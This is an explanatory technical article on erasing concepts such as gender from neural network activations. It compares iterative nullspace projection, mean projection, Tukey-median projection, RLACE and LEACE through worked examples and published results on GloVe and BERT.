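# Error accumulation when erasing concepts from activations one direction at a time

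## What it means to remove a concept from activations

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal numbers so that they no longer carry a chosen piece of information, such as the gender of the person a text describes. A network processes its input through a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In the base version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in much of this research, an activation holds 768 numbers. Researchers treat it as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and most erasure methods delete one or more directions from that space.

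Deleting a concept from activations is seldom exact. Some of the concept may remain, and unrelated information may be lost. Both errors can grow when researchers delete one direction after another, as they often must.

### Directions, probes and class means

A direction is a vector of length one. To find how far an activation x extends along a direction v, multiply the matching entries of the two and add up the results. This sum is the dot product, x · v, and deleting the direction means subtracting that much of v:

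x′ = x − (x · v) v

Take x = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so we subtract 3v = (1.8, 2.4) to get x′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of x′ with v is 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. The point moved a distance of 3, and its component at right angles to v is unchanged. This operation is called an orthogonal projection because it moves every point at right angles onto the subspace where the component along v is zero. An oblique projection also moves points onto a subspace, but at a slant. An eraser is any map that researchers apply to activations to remove a concept, and orthogonal projection is the simplest one.

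One way to choose v is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the technique, in which researchers freeze the network, collect its activations for labelled examples, and train a separate small model on them. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, which is the activation's dot product with the vector of weights, and compares it with a threshold. Projecting that vector's direction out of the activations makes the probe's output the same for every input.

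The other common choice of direction is the difference between the class means. Suppose that activations average (5, 0) for sentences about women and (2, −4) for sentences about men. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and scaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8), the same v as in the example. The projection sends both class means to (3.2, −2.4).

Covariance is another way to express the same gap. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if there is no linear trend. If the label is 1 for women and 0 for men, with equal numbers of each, the covariance of each entry with the label is a quarter of the gap between the class means in that entry, here 0.75 and 1. These covariances are therefore zero exactly when the class means are equal.

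### Why researchers erase concepts

The early motive for removing concepts from activations was fairness. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted decisions on hiring or loans not to depend on an applicant's race, gender or age, and proposed removing these attributes from the activations that a final classifier uses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the idea to language models that screen job candidates. They varied only the signals of race and gender in otherwise identical applications. When the prompt contained realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, even though the prompts warned against bias. Editing the race and gender directions inside the open models they tested brought the gap below 2.5% in every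 case. Privacy is a related motive. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares the activations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but would rather not disclose which patients had a chest tube.

A second use of erasure is scientific, to test whether a network uses a concept. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not whether the network uses it. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of interpretability research, still urge care about what to infer from the mere presence of information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing the concept and measuring whether the network performs worse. In BERT's final layer, a linear probe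 could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase. Yet after they erased that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT therefore didn't need the information at that layer to predict words, though an earlier layer may have used it.

Researchers can also remove a direction to study or change a behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction associated with a divergent mode of response, which the paper calls derailing. Deleting that direction at every layer, called directional ablation, cut derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50. Deleting a random direction left 19. When the experimenters swapped the items used to fit the direction with those used to test it, the count fell from 23 to 5, and deleting a random direction did not change it.

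### Residual information and collateral damage

Residual information is what a newly trained probe can still learn about the concept after erasure. The probe must be new because one whose weight direction the eraser has deleted fails by construction, even though a new probe may find another direction that works nearly as well. It must also be tested on new examples because, as He and colleagues point out, an eraser that equalises the class means does so on the sample used to fit it. A linear probe trained to its optimum on that sample scores exactly at chance there, regardless of how it would perform on other data.

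The probe's accuracy means little until it is compared with the majority-class rate, the score from always guessing the most common label. In the experiments of Elazar and colleagues, a probe for named entities (people, places, organisations) reached 93.5%, about 7 points above its majority rate of 86.1%. A probe for the beginnings of phrases reached 85.1%, which was lower but 26 points above its majority rate of 59.3%. A probe may also memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a check in which Hewitt and Liang gave words random labels and measured how well a probe learned them. Linear probes tended to do well on the real labels and much worse on the random ones, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

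Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained their test probes on the original activations and did not retrain them after the erasure. They make a reasonable case that explaining an existing network requires asking what it already uses, and that its later layers are not retrained after an edit either. To measure completeness for a concept with k values, they compare the probe's output probabilities with a uniform distribution over those values. The score is 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ, where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. With two values and an output of 75% to 25%, δ is 0.25 and completeness is 0.5. A fresh probe, trained after the erasure, is a stricter test and the one that matters for fairness and privacy, where somebody may well train a new classifier on the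 erased activations.

Collateral damage is the loss or distortion of everything other than the target concept. No single number captures it, and researchers use several:

- Mean squared change is the average squared distance that the eraser moves an activation. In the example above the squared distance was 9. The measure is easy to compute, but it treats a shift that the network ignores like one that ruins its output.
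- Rank lost is the drop in the number of independent directions along which the activations vary. One orthogonal projection costs one.
- Task accuracy is performance on some other job. Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their edit lowered the score of Mistral Small 24B from 79.9% to 79.8%, and that of Gemma-3 12B from 73.2% to 69.5%.
- Divergence of outputs compares the network's whole probability distribution before and after. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over possible outputs of p log(p/q), with p the probability before erasure and q the probability after. If two words each had probability 0.5 and now have 0.9 and 0.1, it comes to about 0.51 with natural logarithms. It registers changes that accuracy misses because the top-ranked word stayed the same.

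A drop in task accuracy needs a comparison, because removing enough directions of any kind will harm a network. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran a control that removed the same number of random directions. To erase the labels of grammatical dependency (subject, object and so on), they removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%. Most of the drop would therefore be expected from losing that many dimensions, and is little evidence about grammar.

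The value a component is set to also affects how much the edit damages the model. Setting it to zero can do harm because zero may be far from any value the component normally takes. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing severely impaired the Gemma-3 models. They instead moved each component to the midpoint between the two groups' means. In the example above, where the class means have components of 3 and −2 along v, the midpoint is 0.5.

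It is easy to avoid either error alone. An eraser causes no damage if it does nothing. Sending every activation to the same constant leaves no residue, as *MUtE* (2026) notes, but it also destroys the whole representation. Canby and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity (how little other properties change), which is low if either one is low. Every intervention they tested on BERT had a tradeoff between the two.

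### Rounds, concepts and layers

Applying the same projection twice gives the same result as applying it once. Errors build up because each new deletion differs from the last or the network keeps computing between deletions. Researchers repeat deletions in three situations.

Researchers may run several rounds of erasure on one concept. After they remove the first probe's direction, a retrained probe often still beats the majority rate, so they remove its direction too and retrain again. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced by Ravfogel and colleagues, repeats these steps. For a concept with two values, each round removes at most one dimension. The remaining information about the concept should shrink with each round, but the lost dimensions accumulate, so the choice of when to stop matters. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the latest probe's accuracy on held-out data was within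 one percentage point of the majority rate.

They may remove more concepts, say gender and then race. If the two directions are at right angles, the deletions do not interfere with each other. Otherwise the second projection can put back some of the component that the first one removed. The first deletion has also changed the activations, so an eraser fitted for race on the originals may no longer suit them, and the alternative is refitting, that is, estimating the next eraser on activations that earlier ones have already altered. Karvonen and Marks avoided a sequence by subtracting both corrections at once:

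x′ = x − (x · u₁ − b₁) u₁ − (x · u₂ − b₂) u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the race and gender directions, and b₁ and b₂ are the midpoints. This makes order irrelevant, but the components equal their midpoints for every input only if u₁ and u₂ are at right angles.

Researchers may also delete the concept at more layers. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. After a deletion at one layer, a later layer can recompute the concept from other tokens or from whatever the deletion missed. For this reason, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies a direction linked to capitulation in models, projects the direction out at three points in every layer. However, each deletion changes the input to all later layers, so damage at one layer carries over into the next, and an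 eraser fitted on the unmodified network is applied to activations unlike those it was fitted to.

These situations combine. Karvonen and Marks edited two concepts at every layer and every token position.

### What counts as complete

The weakest of the usual standards is that no linear probe succeeds. This is called linear guardedness, and it has two slightly different definitions. Ravfogel and colleagues require that no linear classifier beat the majority-class rate. *LEACE* (2023) requires that no linear predictor achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (a family that includes the usual training losses for linear classifiers), and proves this equivalent to equal class means. Suppose a linear score gives three women 0, 0 and 3 and three men 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average 1, so a probe trained on this score with the standard logistic loss outputs a constant.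 Yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies five of the six people correctly. Equal means also do not force the AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other) to one half, as He and colleagues point out. The LEACE definition is now more common, partly because an eraser can guarantee equal means on the data it is fitted to.

A stricter standard is that no probe of any kind can recover the concept. Equal averages don't guarantee this. If one group's activations cluster near a centre and the other's form a ring around it, the means coincide and no straight cut separates the groups well, but distance from the centre identifies them perfectly. To rule out every such pattern, the erased activations must have the same distribution for every value of the concept, which makes the two statistically independent. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*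 (2025) states this condition as zero mutual information, meaning that knowing the erased activation does not reduce uncertainty about the concept. Mapping every activation to the same point would satisfy this condition, so the definition in Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham's *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also requires the erased version to retain as much information about the original as any version independent of the concept could.

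Independence is hard to verify. When one probe fails to find the concept, another might still succeed, and mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample. *LEACE* describes an extreme case in which the activations encode the concept cryptographically, so the information would be present but no feasible probe could extract it.

The remaining standard is that the network's behaviour no longer depends on the concept. Karvonen and Marks pursued this standard when they tried to stop interview decisions from varying with race and gender, without trying to remove everything the model represents about either. A network can meet it even when a probe can still recover the concept, because the network may not use all the information in its activations, as was the case with BERT and the beginnings of phrases. Linear guardedness does not guarantee this standard, since a network's later layers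 are nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe cannot detect. Full independence does guarantee it, provided that everything downstream depends on the input only through the erased activations. This condition is easy to violate in a transformer, because if a concept is erased at one token, later layers can still get it from a neighbouring token.

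## Gender in word vectors: thirty-five nullspace projections against one mean projection

Word vectors are the simplest place to study repeated deletion. Each word has one list of numbers that stays the same in every sentence, so a deleted concept cannot return from later layers or neighbouring tokens. GloVe, a widely used set released in 2014, has a version with 300 numbers per word, and researchers erase concepts from it with the same methods they apply to activations. Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on these vectors, removing gender in 35 rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests with a single projection.

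### INLP step by step

INLP starts with vectors that are each labeled for the concept. For a concept with k values, a linear probe has a weight matrix W with k rows, though one row is enough for two values. The probe computes one score per row, the dot product of that row with the vector x. The rowspace of W contains all sums of multiples of its rows. The nullspace contains every vector that W maps to zero, which are the vectors at right angles to all the rows. Any x is the sum of a part in the rowspace and a part in the nullspace, and only the rowspace part affects the scores.

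The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the vectors.
2. Compute the orthogonal projection P onto the probe's nullspace. If W is a single direction w of length one, then P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing and wwᵀ turns x into (x · w) w. This is the deletion of one direction.
3. Apply P to every vector. The probe now gives every word the same score.
4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors. If it still beats the majority-class rate, go back to step 2 with the new probe.

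An orthogonal projection moves each vector to the closest point in the nullspace. For a concept with k > 2 values, a round can remove up to k directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in their experiments, at 35 for GloVe and between 100 and 300 for a set of biographies, rather than stopping when a new probe failed. When they removed race from vectors used to predict the sentiment of tweets, accuracy barely changed over roughly the first 180 rounds, while the gap between racial groups shrank a great deal. After that, accuracy fell faster.

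### Why the rounds fit together

INLP returns the product of all its projections, and a product of projections is not always a projection. For example, if w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), deleting w₁ from (0, 1) changes nothing, because the first entry is already zero. Deleting w₂ then gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component of −0.48 along w₁. Repeating both deletions gives about (−0.17, 0.13), so the result depends on how many times one applies the pair.

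This cannot happen if the directions are at right angles. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP's directions are at right angles if the probe's loss is convex, its weights start at zero, and stochastic gradient descent trains it, which adjusts the weights a little after each example. For a linear probe, the adjustment after example xᵢ is a multiple of xᵢ, so the final weights are a weighted sum of the training vectors. In the second round, every training vector has already lost its component along w₁, so any weighted sum of them also has none, and w₂ · w₁ = 0. The same argument covers every later round. The weights must start at zero because training could not remove an initial component along w₁.

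Multiplying out the two projections shows what orthogonality achieves:

P₂P₁ = (I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ + (w₂ · w₁) w₂w₁ᵀ

The last term is zero. The remaining expression does not depend on the order of the two projections, applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, and it sends both w₁ and w₂ to zero. It is the orthogonal projection onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, so INLP's later projections do not restore a direction it has already removed.

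That holds in exact arithmetic, but computers keep only a limited number of digits. The computed w₂ is very slightly off the right angle, each multiplication adds its own rounding error, and every later product inherits the errors of the earlier ones. After hundreds of rounds the running product may no longer be quite a projection. Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this by adding instead of multiplying. Let Rᵢ be the projection onto the rowspace of the i-th probe, which is wᵢwᵢᵀ for a single direction. Then

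N(w₁) ∩ … ∩ N(wₙ) = N(R₁ + … + Rₙ)

where N stands for the nullspace. To see why, multiply the sum by x on both sides: xᵀ(R₁ + … + Rₙ)x is equal to (x · w₁)² + … + (x · wₙ)². A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the sum of the Rᵢ maps x to zero exactly when x is at right angles to every wᵢ. In each round they compute one fresh projection from this sum and apply it to the original vectors, so errors no longer compound from product to product. The result is also a valid projection when the three conditions fail, for example because the weights started from random values.

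Because the deleted directions are orthogonal, the damage is also easy to calculate. If two vectors x and x′ are a distance d apart, deleting w reduces their squared distance to d² − (x · w − x′ · w)². Two words with the same component along w stay the same distance apart, and Ravfogel and colleagues use this to argue that one round does little harm to anything but the concept. Over many rounds, however, the losses add up. Suppose two words are 10 apart and differ by 1 along each of 35 deleted directions. No single round brings them closer by more than 0.07, but after all 35 they are √65, or about 8.1, apart. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) cite a related objection by Kumar and colleagues that every projection shortens the vectors, and enough projections shrink the whole representation to zero.

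### Why one round leaves a residue

A probe's direction separates the groups, but it need not be the direction in which their means differ. Write δ for the difference between the class means. Projecting out w leaves a difference of

δ′ = δ − (δ · w) w

whose length is that of δ times the sine of the angle between δ and w. It is zero only if w is parallel to δ.

In a small example, two equally large groups are normally distributed, with means that differ by δ = (3, 4). In both groups the first entry has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the entries are uncorrelated. The best linear probe divides each entry's difference in means by its variance, which gives weights in the proportion (1/3, 4), and it classifies 98% of cases correctly. The probe's direction is 32 degrees away from δ. After projecting it out, the means are still 2.66 apart, and a new probe reaches 67%. INLP would then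 run a second round, which would remove the only remaining dimension and turn every vector into zero. Projecting out δ instead reduces a new probe's accuracy to 50% in one step and keeps the other dimension.

The probe in the GloVe experiment was a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundary so that the gap between the two groups is as wide as possible. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that when the groups are separable, the SVM's direction depends only on the points nearest the boundary and ignores those deeper inside, which make up most of each group. They draw two data sets with the same outline, one filled evenly and the other unevenly. The SVM finds the same direction in both. Deleting that direction mixes the groups well in the evenly filled set but leaves them fairly easy to separate in the uneven one. For separable groups, the projection guarantees only that any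 new boundary will have at least one point on the wrong side.

### Thirty-five rounds on GloVe

Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words and measured each word's component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male-biased, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased, and 7,500 with almost no component in either direction as neutral. They held out 30% of the words for testing, trained the SVM to tell the three classes apart, and ran 35 rounds.

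Before erasure, a linear probe separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, as expected, since a single direction had produced the labels. Deleting that direction is not enough, because many others correlate with it. *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post about the method by Ravfogel and Elazar, reports that accuracy was still 98.7% after they removed the directions he − she, John − Mary and father − mother. Removing the first direction that INLP learned brought accuracy to 86%.

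Ten rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, from pairs such as woman and man or daughter and son, reduced it only to 80.7%. The hand-picked directions probably overlap a good deal because they are all variations on the same contrast, whereas each round of INLP finds a direction that still predicts the label. After all 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, against a chance level of 50%.

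Much of the gender information remained in nonlinear form. A neural network with one hidden layer, newly trained on the erased vectors, recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues mention in a footnote that another nonlinear classifier, an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares vectors by distance, did no better than chance. When Iskander and colleagues ran INLP on the male-biased and female-biased words from the same data, an RBF classifier averaged 94.4% accuracy over five runs, while a linear one was at 55.0%. Their runs were not identical to the original, as the higher linear accuracy shows. But their result carries more weight, because a classifier with poor settings can fail to find information that is there. RBF classifiers are especially sensitive to the setting that controls how quickly similarity falls off with distance.

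Groupings by gender partly survived as well. When an algorithm sorted the vectors into two clusters without seeing the labels, the clusters at first matched gender perfectly, but after INLP the match fell to 0.31% on a scale from 0 to 100%. A test based on near neighbours suggested that more of the grouping remained. For each profession in a list, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest words had originally leaned towards one gender, and correlated this count with the profession's own original lean. The correlation was 0.852 before erasure and 0.734 after it. Iskander and colleagues found 0.73 in their rerun. But this measure may overstate how much gender information remains. "Chemist" will stay close to other scientific words because they share a subject, and if those words once leaned male, the count will stay high for reasons that have little to do with gender.

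After the 35 projections, the word vectors scored higher on four tests of word similarity, so these tests gave no sign of damage. One of them, SimLex-999, contains 999 word pairs with human ratings of how similar the words are. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the vectors' similarities, and it rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues called the size of the change surprising, since a projection loses information by definition. They suggested that many word vectors have a large gender component that plays no part in human judgements of similarity, but did not test the idea.

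Other results suggested that INLP had also changed things unrelated to gender. Before erasure, the nearest neighbours of "James" were John, William and Thomas. Afterwards they were "jassie", "nightfire" and "perse". The neighbours of "Robert" changed from Richard, William and James to "pattinson", "mccammon" and "blacksportsonline". Ravfogel and colleagues interpret such shifts as a move from gendered first names towards gender-neutral surnames, which fits "pattinson" but hardly "nightfire". They published the erased vectors, but on the page for their code, *nullspace projection* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), they urge users not to treat the vectors as gender-neutral, because the work used one simple definition of gender association and only certain tests.

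### Three hundred rounds on biographies

The second main experiment used a practical task, predicting a person's profession from a short biography. The dataset contained 393,423 biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Ravfogel and colleagues ran each biography through BERT, without retraining it, and took the final-layer activation at the marker that opens the input. They then ran 300 rounds of INLP on these activations and retrained the layer that predicts the profession.

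They changed INLP by training the probe in each round only on people from one randomly chosen profession. This pushes INLP to remove gender within professions too. A whole data set can be guarded while gender remains easy to predict among, say, nurses alone, because patterns in different professions may cancel out.

Erasure reduced accuracy at predicting the profession from 80.9% to 75.2%. Bias was measured by taking the share of women in each profession whom the classifier got right, subtracting the share for men, and combining these gaps over all 28 professions as a root mean square. This measure fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The classifier also did relatively better on women in professions with more women, with a correlation of 0.883 before erasure and 0.470 after. Roughly half of the bias therefore remained on either measure.

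The cause of the almost six-point loss in accuracy is unclear. Three hundred rounds can remove 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions, or 39%, and without a random-projection control, one cannot separate the effect of losing those dimensions from the effect of losing gender, which is correlated with profession. In the same experiment, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0% after 150 rounds on averaged word vectors, but rose from 78.2% to 80.1% after 100 rounds on plain word counts. Word counts have one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so 100 rounds remove only a tiny fraction of the dimensions. These results are consistent with lost dimensions causing a large part of the loss in accuracy.

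The learned directions also suggest that INLP removed more than gender. Ravfogel and Elazar looked for the words closest to the first 15 directions found in the averaged word vectors. The first direction seems to capture pronouns, and the third captures first names and other gendered words. Other directions link words to gender in ways that are harder to explain, such as "manufacturer" and "specifications" to biographies of men. These links may reflect real differences in how people write about men and women, or accidents of the sample. INLP deletes both kinds because its probes use whatever predicts the label in the training data.

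Iskander and colleagues later applied INLP to biographies with BERT. Their run reproduced the loss of accuracy better than the narrowing of the gap between women and men. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.7%, but the gap narrowed only from 15.6 to 13.5 percentage points.

### One projection instead of thirty-five

Mean projection uses no probe and projects out δ once. The two class means then coincide, which is enough for linear guardedness in the *LEACE* sense. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) state the condition for any number of classes as requiring each class mean to equal the overall mean after erasure. With k classes, this takes at most k − 1 directions, because the differences between the k class means span at most k − 1 dimensions. Those differences are seldom at right angles, so it is better to remove the whole subspace they span than to delete them one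 at a time.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues ran mean projection on the same GloVe words. One projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on male-biased and female-biased words to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Adding the neutral words lowers chance accuracy to one in three. On this three-way task, mean projection reached 34.2% with two directions, and INLP was at 34.9% after 12 rounds. The table compares the two methods on the other tests, using INLP's results after 35 rounds.

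| Measure | Original | INLP, 35 rounds | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy, linear probe | 100% | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| Gender accuracy, neural network | – | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| Changed neighbours, 40 random words | – | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours, given names | – | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| Bias by neighbours | 0.852 | 0.734 | 0.745 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.489 | 0.385 |
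| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.799 | 0.690 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.698 | 0.589 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.728 | 0.691 |

The neighbour counts are the clearest sign of collateral damage. Haghighatkhah and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after each erasure. INLP replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours, and mean projection replaced 8. Some of INLP's replacements were acceptable. For "order", it replaced "purchase" with "ordered", and for "aerospace", it replaced "engineering" and "automotive" with "aeronautics" and "aeronautical". But gender has no evident bearing on "order" or "aerospace", so erasing it should not have changed their neighbours.

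Some change is desirable for given names, because the neighbours of a man's name are mostly other men's names. Mean projection replaced 24 of 66 neighbours. Fourteen of the new neighbours were given names, five of them of the opposite gender, and "James" kept John, William and Thomas as neighbours. INLP replaced 56 neighbours, and 46 of the new ones were not ordinary given names.

The comparison is a little unfair to INLP. Linear accuracy was already at chance after 14 rounds, so a strict stopping rule would have omitted the last 21 of the 35. Those extra rounds may have caused some of the 43 changed neighbours, although even 14 projections remove many more dimensions than the single mean projection.

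There is also no sign that the 35 rounds of INLP hide gender from a nonlinear classifier better than mean projection does. A neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. Without error bars, we can't conclude much from the 3.4-point gap.

 

The result was closer on the BERT biographies. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed one mean difference for each of the 28 professions, so they removed at most 28 directions, while INLP ran 300 rounds. After mean projection, the classifier predicted professions with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% after INLP. But INLP reduced the gap between women and men by 64.3%, compared with 52.2% for mean projection. With averaged word vectors, mean projection reduced the gap more, by 49.5% compared with 43.4% for INLP.

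### The random-projection test

INLP's large gain on SimLex-999 still seemed to favour it over mean projection. If the gain came from removing subtle traces of gender, as Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested, then mean projection was missing those traces, because its score barely moved. Haghighatkhah and colleagues first looked at when the gain occurred. INLP's score was stable for about eight rounds, rose mostly between rounds 8 and 14, and then levelled off. A linear probe for gender was already close to chance by round 8, so the rise came when little linear gender information was left to remove.

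They then replaced the later rounds with random deletions. They drew the random directions from the span of the data and weighted them by how much the vectors vary along each principal component, so the deletions tended to hit directions that carry a lot of variation. They ran each of three versions 500 times:

| Procedure | Mean SimLex-999 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 random projections | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
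| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 | 0.47 to 0.50 |

INLP's 0.489 lies within the intervals of both mixed procedures. Random projections alone gain 0.074, nearly two thirds of INLP's gain of 0.116, and mean projection followed by random ones gains about nine tenths as much as INLP. The late rounds of INLP therefore appear to help mainly by removing dimensions, and random directions do almost as well. Removing gender also seems to help, since random projections alone score lower than INLP.

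The control matched INLP's number of rounds, but a three-class probe can remove up to three directions per round, so INLP may have deleted more dimensions than the random procedures did. If so, the loss of dimensions could explain even more of the gain than it appears to from these figures.

Deleting 35 random directions destroys information but raises the SimLex score, so a higher score is no evidence that an eraser left the rest of the vectors intact. The score does not rise in every run. Iskander and colleagues measured a slight fall after INLP, from 0.400 to 0.389, but they used a different correlation coefficient and stopped once linear classifiers failed, which may have been before most of the rise.

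Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied the same control to the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether, for example, men's names are closer to career words and women's names to family words. A score of zero means no association. On career and family, the original score was 0.738. One round of INLP reduced it to 0.278, mean projection to 0.173, and 35 rounds of INLP to 0.008. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections brought the average score about as low as 35 rounds of INLP, so the 0.008 does not show an advantage for the extra INLP rounds. Random projections on the original vectors slightly raised the score in most runs, so the reduction depended on removing gender first.

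The WEAT scores also give little support to the idea that each INLP round removes a bit more bias. They fell to the level of mean projection within two to four rounds, rose again, and dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. On the test that compares science with art, the final score was −0.310, an association in the opposite direction, compared with 0.110 after mean projection. Each WEAT test uses small sets of words, so its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to bias.

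Researchers still use INLP despite these findings. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP and mention neither alternative, some of which use INLP.

### Outliers and the Tukey median

Mean projection has its own weakness, because a few extreme points can pull a class's mean away from most of the class. Suppose ten male-biased words have the vector (0, 0), nine female-biased words have the vector (1, 0), and a tenth female-biased word has (1, 20). The female-biased mean is (1, 2), so mean projection removes the direction (1, 2). Along the remaining dimension, the male-biased words lie at 0, nine of the female-biased words lie at 0.89, and the outlier lies at −8.05. The two means are now equal, but a threshold at 0.45 still classifies 19 of the 20 words correctly.

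Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a Tukey median, which extends the ordinary median to many dimensions. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points on either side of any flat boundary through it, counting those on the boundary. A Tukey median is a point of greatest depth, so any flat boundary through it has many data points on both sides. In the example, the medians are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Deleting the direction between them puts nine female-biased words exactly on top of the ten male-biased ones, and the best linear classifier then gets only 11 of 20 words right.

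After this projection, every linear classifier provably makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. The projection sends both medians to the same point, and any boundary through that point leaves at least that many words of each class on the wrong side. Any other boundary is a parallel shift of one through the point, and a shift can correct errors in only one class, so the other class's errors remain.

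The guarantee is weak in high dimensions. If the smaller class has m points in d dimensions, its median has a depth of at least m/(d + 1). With 7,500 words per class and 300 dimensions, this guarantees at least 25 errors among 15,000 words. No other choice of a single direction can guarantee more, because Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct data on which, after any single projection, some linear classifier makes at most m/d errors, rounded up, which is again 25. In the worst case, one projection can therefore leave two classes almost perfectly separable.

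Computing an exact Tukey median also takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions, and the fast approximations may have far smaller depth. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore tested only mean projection and recommend it in practice. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues suggest addressing the same weakness with less computation, by finding and removing outliers before computing the class means. In the example, dropping the one extreme word gives the same direction as the Tukey medians.

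## LEACE: removing all linear information in one step

Mean projection can bring a linear probe to chance with one deletion, where INLP needs many. But many other erasers can do this too, and mean projection can change the activations more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the eraser that brings linear probes to chance with the smallest average change to the activations. It is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift. *LEACE* gives a formula for it that uses only the means and covariances of the data, so fitting it requires no probe.

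### RLACE: choosing the projection through a game

A year before LEACE, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proposed a method called RLACE, which treats erasure as a game. One player picks the weights θ of a linear predictor to make its loss low. The other picks an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions to make the loss high:

min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

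Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ is its label and ℓ is the loss. INLP optimises only the predictor. It deletes the direction that the current probe uses, which may not be the deletion that increases the next probe's loss the most.

For linear regression, both the direction INLP deletes and the best direction to delete have exact formulas. Let the rows of X be the activations and y the labels, both with their means subtracted. The best regression weights are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and INLP's first round deletes that direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the best direction to delete is Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance between the activations and the labels. Deleting it makes that covariance zero, so linear regression can do no better than predict the mean label. If the label has two values, Xᵀy points along δ, the difference between the class means, so mean projection deletes the optimal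 direction.

The RLACE paper gives no such formula for classification, and the game is hard to optimise directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger, convex set that includes these averages. It repeatedly takes a gradient step for the predictor, takes another for the matrix P, and moves P back into the set.

RLACE brought linear accuracy at predicting gender close to 50% by deleting one dimension from GloVe word vectors. On the same words, INLP had found many perpendicular directions that all predicted gender, which suggested that the concept occupied many dimensions. The other directions had predicted gender because they shared part of the difference between the two genders' means, and one well-chosen deletion removes that difference from all of them.

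### Why equal class means are the exact condition

*LEACE* explains why one direction is enough. For a concept whose values all occur in the data, three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- All the classes have the same mean activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with every label, where each class has its own label, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everything else.

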